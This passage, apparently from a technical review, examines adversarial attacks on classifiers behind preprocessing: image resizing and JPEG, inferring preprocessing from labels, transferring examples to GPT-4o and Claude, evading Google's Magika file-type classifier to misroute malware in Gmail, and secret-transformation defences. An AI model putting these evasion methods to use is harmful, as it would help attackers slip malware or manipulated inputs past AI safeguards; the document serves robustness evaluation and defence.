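| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 | Over 100% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | Over 100% |

The paper's headline claim that attacks are up to seven times less effective on the pipeline compares 3.7 on the bare classifier with 28.5 behind a resizing step. The 28.5 is for HSJA with its default step size and nearest-neighbour resizing, and tuning lowers it to 16.5, or 4.6 times the bare figure. But the tuned attack needs 25.5 behind bilinear resizing, so the factor of seven remains after tuning with that resizing method.

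The aware attack needs a smaller change behind 4-bit quantisation and JPEG than on M alone. One reason is that rounding sometimes enlarges a change. With 4 bits, raising a pixel value from 110 to 111 changes M's input from 102 to 119, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can look for such values. Compression may also lower M's confidence in the right answer before the attack.

An attacker who knows P still has to tune the attack. Against JPEG at quality 60, the aware attack needed 22.2 with its default setting, while a tuned attack that ignored JPEG needed only 9.2.

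The aware attacks also recover much less when a service chains several steps, as real ones do. The targeted attack QEBA needed 19.1 on the bare classifier. Behind resizing, cropping and 8-bit quantisation, it needed 122.4 when unaware of P and 97.9 when aware, so knowing P recovered about a quarter of the loss. With JPEG at quality 60 instead of quantisation, the figures were 283.1 and 153.7, so knowing P recovered about half of the loss. The paper's claim that its attacks work as well on the pipeline as on the model alone holds for most single steps, but not for these chains.

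Attackers who did not know the preprocessor could not compensate with extra queries. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the budget from 500 to 50,000 queries for nearest-neighbour resizing and for JPEG compression. The perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the attack that ignored the preprocessor always needed larger perturbations than the one that accounted for it.

### Larger pictures and larger distances

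Part of the loss behind resizing comes from how the study measures it. The ℓ2 size of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, even if each pixel changes by the same amount. A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 16.5 on a picture 1,024 pixels wide changes a typical colour value by about 2.4/255, and so does one of 3.6 on a picture 224 pixels wide. Measured per pixel, the unaware attacker does no worse against nearest-neighbour resizing than against bare M. The aware attacker does better, with a typical change of about 0.5/255.

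*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports the same effect as a gain for the attacker because it divides the perturbation's ℓ2 size by the factor by which P shrinks the picture. The attacked model was a ResNet-50 that takes pictures 224 pixels wide, and the original pictures were 672 pixels wide and resized with a common linear method. The table gives the median perturbation that HSJA needed with 20,000 queries and the share of pictures on which a perturbation of 1.0 was enough.

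| Attack | Median perturbation (adjusted) | Success within 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the bare model | 0.94 | 53% |
| On the pipeline, unaware of the resizing | 0.82 | 60% |
| On the pipeline, aware of the resizing | 0.28 | 90% |

Multiplying the pipeline figures by three undoes the adjustment. The unaware attack then needs about 2.5, which is 2.6 times the bare figure, and the aware attack needs 0.84, slightly less than the bare figure. The two studies therefore agree, and their apparent conflict is over which measure better reflects what a person would notice. Neither result applies when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, such as 4/255, because the few pixels that the resizing step keeps must still change as much as they would on bare M.

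The aware attacker's advantage depends on the resizing method. *Adversarial Preprocessing* traced an older attack, which hides a different picture inside a large one, to the way resizing combines downsampling with a weighted average of nearby pixels. If the average covers only a few pixels, most of the picture doesn't affect the result, and the attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that do. If the method averages every pixel in each block equally, the attacker loses this option and, by the formula for A⁺, has to change every pixel in a block by as much as the resized pixel must change.

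Adding a filter in front of a weak resizing method is a less reliable defence. With a median filter, which replaces vulnerable pixels with the middle value of their neighbourhood, the aware attack still needed a smaller perturbation (0.68) than on the bare model (0.94). Replacing vulnerable pixels with a random pixel from the neighbourhood removed the attack's advantage, because on average this weights all the pixels equally.

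*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* also tested a commercial service, Tencent's image analysis API, on 100 pictures with 3,000 queries each. Attacks that exploited the resizing of large pictures succeeded 51.7% of the time within an adjusted perturbation of 2.0, compared with 21.8% for attacks on small pictures. The queries cost $1.18 per picture.

### Inferring the preprocessing from the answers

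An attacker can often work out the preprocessing step P from the labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues guess P, then test the guess with two almost identical pictures on either side of a decision boundary, where a slight disturbance is likely to change at least one label. They alter both pictures in a way that the guessed P would erase. If the guess is right, the labels cannot change, so they accept the guess when the labels stay the same over repeated trials.

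Each experiment tested this on ten random public ImageNet classifiers from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Finding a crop took 52 queries on average and finding a JPEG quality took 70. Finding a resizing setting took 632 if the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 if the attacker considered just the sizes in common use. The attacker needs to find these settings only once per service, whereas the attack itself uses thousands of queries per picture.

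The test aims for at most a 1% chance of accepting a wrong guess, but Sitawarin and colleagues report no error rate, although they could check their answers against the models' published settings. The method also needs the true P to be among the guesses, so it could fail on an unusual component.

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, inferred the preprocessing of services that answer questions about pictures. The models behind these services usually cut a picture into square patches. Hu and colleagues asked them to count the cells in coloured grids and found that accuracy dropped whenever the edges of the cells fell between patches. This pattern reveals the patch size and, with some padding, the size to which the service resizes pictures. The method gave the right patch sizes for open Qwen models, whose settings are public. For GPT-4o, the results strongly favoured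 a picture width of 512 pixels over three alternatives, but the true setting is private. A full run took about 48,000 queries, and a smaller run that showed the same pattern cost $10 to $50.

### Finished examples carried over from the bare model

The distances that Sitawarin and colleagues report are weak evidence about transfer. An unaware attack on T needs a perturbation of 16.5, but the aware attack finds one of 3.6 that also works. An attack on M might not have found that smaller perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the averaging component could be fooled within the budget, but not by the example made on M.

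If an example made on M also fools T, then T has an adversarial example at that distance, so high transfer from M to T implies that T is vulnerable to direct attack. When P crops or resizes and the attacker knows P, the bypassing attack makes an example on M's own input and then builds a larger picture that P turns back into that example. This guarantees transfer, apart from small errors when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary image file.

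Doing the two steps separately can still make the attack less effective. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* compares attacking T as a whole with finishing an example on the small picture and then hiding it in the large one. The second approach needed much larger perturbations. Behind the median filter, it even did worse when the attack on M had used more queries. More queries bring the example closer to M's decision boundary, so a small error in transferring it to the large picture is probably enough to stop it from fooling M.

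Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, measured what happens when the attacker makes no allowance for P. They used four attacks to make a ResNet152V2 classify cats as dogs, and made 150 examples with each. The attacks used the model's confidence scores and a perturbation budget of about 26/255. They then saved the examples as JPEGs and counted an example as surviving if its confidence score fell by less than 0.05.

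| Attack | Surviving JPEG | Median loss of confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECLIPSE (their own) | 18.7% | 0.15 |
| Square | 15.3% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.50 |

The two attacks that make coarser changes did best. ECLIPSE blurs its estimated gradients, as Sharma and colleagues did against the denoiser. With the blur, 28 of its 150 examples survived, compared with one without it. ECLIPSE's lead over Square is five examples and could be chance.

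The survival rate can understate the transfer rate, because an example can lose more than 0.05 of its confidence and still get the label "dog". The 89% success rate after compression given for ECLIPSE in the paper's conclusion overstates it, because that figure is the share of examples that lost less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an example counted as a success could end up with a score barely above 0.2. The study also tests only JPEG compression, at an unstated quality, despite its broader claims about real-world conditions.

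Other tasks give very different results. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that choose where to click on a screenshot. Applying JPEG compression at quality 75 or a light blur to finished adversarial examples reduced their success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. The paper warns that an attack designed with the preprocessing in mind might do better. By contrast, *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that most attacks on detectors of AI-generated images still worked after JPEG compression or blur. Light compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression made them worse even without an attack.

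Knowing P also improves transfer from unrelated surrogates. Hu and colleagues made targeted examples on three public image models with a budget of 8/255. With generic preprocessing in front of the surrogates, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer 78.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 did 13.5% of the time. Putting each service's inferred preprocessing in front of the surrogates raised these rates to 86.5% and 18.5%. The second set of examples was also designed to fail under the other service's preprocessing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing P. Both gains are far smaller than the difference between the two services.

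An attacker who doesn't know P can prepare for several possibilities. Face recognition systems first find and crop the face, and they use different detectors to do this. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that varying the image to imitate this step improved transfer to systems with other detectors more than generic shifts and rotations did. Varying the image this way slightly weakened the attack when the attacker had already guessed the right detector.

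### What a test of the bare model is worth to an operator

A test of bare M does not always give the worst case for a service that preprocesses its images. With a single crop or nearest-neighbour resize, an informed attacker needs a change of about the same total ℓ2 size as on bare M. With JPEG at quality 60, the informed attacker needed a change less than half as large as on bare M, so the bare test overstates robustness. Known attacks do much worse against a chain of preprocessing steps than against bare M, but nobody has shown that better attacks could not close the gap.

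Testing the classifier without the preprocessing step P often greatly overstates the success of an attacker who ignores P and sends finished examples. Almost none of the SimBA examples still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression, although the attack had succeeded on the classifier alone. But a few hundred queries may reveal P, so the operator can't assume that every attacker will ignore it.

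The operator therefore needs to attack the whole service with a tuned attack that accounts for every preprocessing step, and separately pass examples made on M through the same steps. Operators can do this more easily than attackers because they already know P and can run as many queries as they like. If the test shows that sending large pictures helps attackers, switching to a resizing method that weights all pixels equally removes the cause. The new method may slightly change M's accuracy on clean pictures, so it needs testing too.

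## Hidden preprocessing in a production file classifier

An operator can make P harder to guess by choosing a setting that nobody else uses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Magika, Google's neural network for identifying file types. Gmail used Magika to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment.

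### Which bytes the classifier reads

Gmail first runs a fast scan on attachments for signs of known malware. It then uses file-type classifiers, including Magika, to choose a specialised scanner for each file, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it, in which case the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

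Magika takes 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. It passes these 1,536 bytes to a convolutional network, which gives a probability for each possible file type. The step that selects the bytes is P, and the network is M. As with a crop, changing the bytes that P discards has no effect. P discards more than 99.9% of a three-million-byte file.

The perturbation budget here is the number of bytes changed. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this measures an attacker's effort only loosely, because malware does not have to look like the original to a person. An attacker can change any number of bytes as long as the file still opens and works.

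At the start of the study, Gmail used the Magika parameters that Google had published, so an attacker didn't need transfer. In direct attacks that didn't have to keep the files working, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the test files. When the files had to keep working, 13 bytes were enough for 90% across seven common formats. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to their own account. It arrived, though they also had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks. This shows that misrouting can let malware through, but one file is too few to estimate how often it would.

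### Transfer to a private model

The simplest remedy is to retrain the network and keep the new parameters private. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker still knows the architecture and training code and can collect similar files. They tested transfer on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised.

Ten-byte changes found using one surrogate, trained from a different random starting point, fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for a direct attack that changed ten bytes. With enough surrogates, searching for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as a direct attack. Changing the private model's architecture also reduced transfer from a single surrogate, but training surrogates with varied architectures again helped the attacker.

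They also tried a method from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, in which the defender instead fine-tunes the published model so that its gradients have a low cosine similarity to the private model's. As with luring, the attacker studies one model while the defender hides the model under attack. The method also reduced transfer, until the attacker fine-tuned more surrogates in the same way.

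### Hiding the positions of the bytes

The next defence changes P. The private model still reads three slices with a total of 1,536 bytes, but the defender secretly chooses where each slice starts and how long it is. The attacker knows this procedure but not the chosen positions and lengths. The defender trains M on the bytes that the new P selects, so the target differs from the attacker's surrogate in both P and M, and any fall in transfer combines the effects of both differences.

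Hiding the positions made transfer much less successful when Nasr and colleagues used a single surrogate. They then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions and optimised the adversarial examples against their average loss. The success rate rose as they added surrogates and eventually passed 90%. They conclude that a well-resourced attacker can defeat this defence, but they don't report what the surrogates cost to train.

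Attackers defeat random resizing with the same kind of averaging, but resizing a picture again takes almost no time, while each new set of byte positions here needs its own trained network.

The attacker can look for changes that work for most slice positions instead of finding the right ones. Suppose the defender can move each of the three slices by up to 300 bytes in either direction. Each slice then has 601 possible positions, which gives about 217 million combinations even if the slice lengths stay fixed. The 4,096 surrogates would cover at most 0.002% of these. But a byte at the centre of the original middle slice would still be inside the slice for 512 of its 601 positions, or 85%. Changes near the centre therefore usually reach M, though at a different place in its input. A convolutional network often responds similarly to a pattern that has moved, which may help such changes transfer,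 but Nasr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An attacker who can query the private model can also narrow down the positions by sending test files with shifted contents, much as one can infer an image service's preprocessing from the labels it returns. Training the surrogates on the likely positions reduced the computation needed to find transferable examples, but the search still took more computation than when the defender used the published positions.

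### The keyed transformation that Gmail adopted

For the production system, Nasr and colleagues replaced the hidden positions with a transformation that depends on a secret key. P divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten rounds. The defender then trains M on the scrambled bytes.

In a standard AES round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the output. An attacker without the key can predict which four bytes of M's input will change but not their new values, because only the values depend on the key. After two rounds, the same change affects all 16 bytes. This spread probably explains why the classifier became less accurate on ordinary files as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. With one round, they report little loss of accuracy and an added delay of less than a microsecond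 per file.

They trained 512 surrogates with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even changes to 50 bytes fooled the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be transfer, because changing many bytes at random can also make the classifier fail.

This is a large improvement, but the paper's main comparison exaggerates what the key contributes. The 90% success rate before the defence, with 13 bytes, comes from a direct attack, while the 20% comes from a transferred one. Keeping the parameters private would have lowered the success rate even without a key. The comparison with hidden positions is also uneven, since the attacker had up to 4,096 surrogates against that defence and only 512 against the key. Running both defences against the same number of surrogates and the same number of changed bytes would show how much the key adds.

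The defence also protects against only some attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the private model directly worked better than transfer, and they warn that an attacker with enough queries could still succeed. They worked with Google to deploy the keyed version in Gmail and report that none of their attacks work against the deployed system.

### How long a secret setting protects

Hiding the slice positions failed to protect the model even though there were far too many combinations to try. Protection depends on how differently the possible settings treat the same change. Moving a slice slightly leaves most of the same bytes in M's input, so one adversarial example can work for many positions. A different key changes the values that M receives throughout the file, so an attacker can carry over much less from one surrogate to another.

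Defenders usually replace a leaked secret. Changing the byte positions would help against an attacker who had worked them out exactly, and it might stop particular files that had already got through. But it would do little against the large ensemble, which the attacker trained to cover the whole range of positions. The attacker could use the same surrogates after every change, while the defender would have to train a new network each time.

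The protection therefore lasts as long as attackers cannot train enough surrogates or have no reason to. For the keyed version, nobody knows how many surrogates would be enough, or whether any number would be. The test with 512 surrogates gives only a lower limit on the effort needed with that budget and method.

### Surrogates trained on the defence's answers

The surrogates for the keyed version learned from files the attacker had collected. An attacker with query access could instead train a surrogate on the private model's outputs. The surrogate would learn to imitate M∘P as a whole, so the attacker wouldn't need to identify P.

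Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, used this approach against nine defences for image classifiers:

1. Send pictures to the defended model and record its labels.
2. Train a surrogate on these pictures and labels.
3. Use the surrogate's gradients to alter the pictures, ask the defended model to label the new versions, and train again.
4. After several rounds, run an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and send the results to the defended model.

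On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, seven of the nine defences added fewer than 25 percentage points to the accuracy of an undefended classifier under the same type of attack.

Several of the weak defences put a component in front of the classifier. ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds each picture with two neural networks, made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and added an average of 8.8 points on Fashion-MNIST. Feature Distillation, a modified form of JPEG compression, added 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the training data. Against attackers with less data, it did about as well as no defence or worse.

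A component could stop some adversarial examples and still get one of these low scores, because the measure appears to count errors on clean pictures too. It would score close to zero if it caused as many errors as it prevented. Feature Distillation lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by 21.5 points. In a separate test, C&W examples from a surrogate trained without queries left the undefended classifier's accuracy almost unchanged at 92.3%. With Feature Distillation in front of the classifier, accuracy was 24.8 points lower, roughly the same loss as on clean pictures.

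In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), Acharya, Barnett and colleagues attack classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. In the physical tests, a neural network denoiser cleans each scanned picture before classification. For each classifier, they trained a surrogate on 32,000 pictures labelled by the denoiser and classifier together. They then made adversarial examples on the surrogate, printed them and scanned them.

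The result depended heavily on how the attack limited its changes. For the classifier ResNet20, an attack that limited the sum of all pixel changes reduced accuracy to 60.4%. Limiting the largest change to any pixel left accuracy at 100%, and limiting the ℓ2 norm of the changes left it at 99.0%. In a digital test without the denoiser, the attack that limited the sum had reduced accuracy only to 93.8%. The surrogate in that test was also a less accurate copy of its target, so the comparison doesn't show that the denoiser helped the attacker.

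### Barrier zones

The defence that did best in *Beware the Black-Box* uses several secret transformations at once. With eight classifiers, it adds 66.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against MIM. *BUZz* (2019) introduced the defence as "buffer zones", and *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) developed it under the name "barrier zones".

Each classifier Cⱼ has its own front component, which computes Ax + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are secret, and then resizes the result. The defender trains each classifier on pictures transformed by its own component. The system returns a label only if all the classifiers agree, and otherwise treats the input as an attack. An attacker must therefore find one perturbation that produces the same wrong label after every transformation.

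Barrier zones use the same kind of vote as the comparison between M and the luring network's T, and they have the same problem with false alarms. A barrier zone defense with eight classifiers lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.8% to 75.7%. Weaker transformations reduce accuracy less but, according to *BUZz*, let more adversarial examples through.

Mahmood and colleagues report a robust accuracy above 85% against query attacks, ordinary transfer attacks and attacks that use surrogates trained on the defence's answers. This figure covers only pictures that the defence classifies correctly without an attack, and it counts a rejected input as a success. If clean accuracy is 75.7%, a robust accuracy of 85% means that the defence both classifies the picture correctly without an attack and withstands the attack for only about 64% of all pictures.

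Acharya and colleagues also tested barrier zones, but they describe them only as a vote between different classifiers, with no secret transformation for each one. So their results are evidence about voting rather than hiding P.

None of the attacks in *Besting the Black-Box* used a large ensemble of models trained on different possible transformations, the approach Nasr and colleagues took for byte positions. An attacker could sample many combinations of A, b and the picture size, train a classifier for each combination, and look for perturbations that make all the classifiers give the same wrong label. If these perturbations also got past the vote, using several secrets would have the same weakness as using one.
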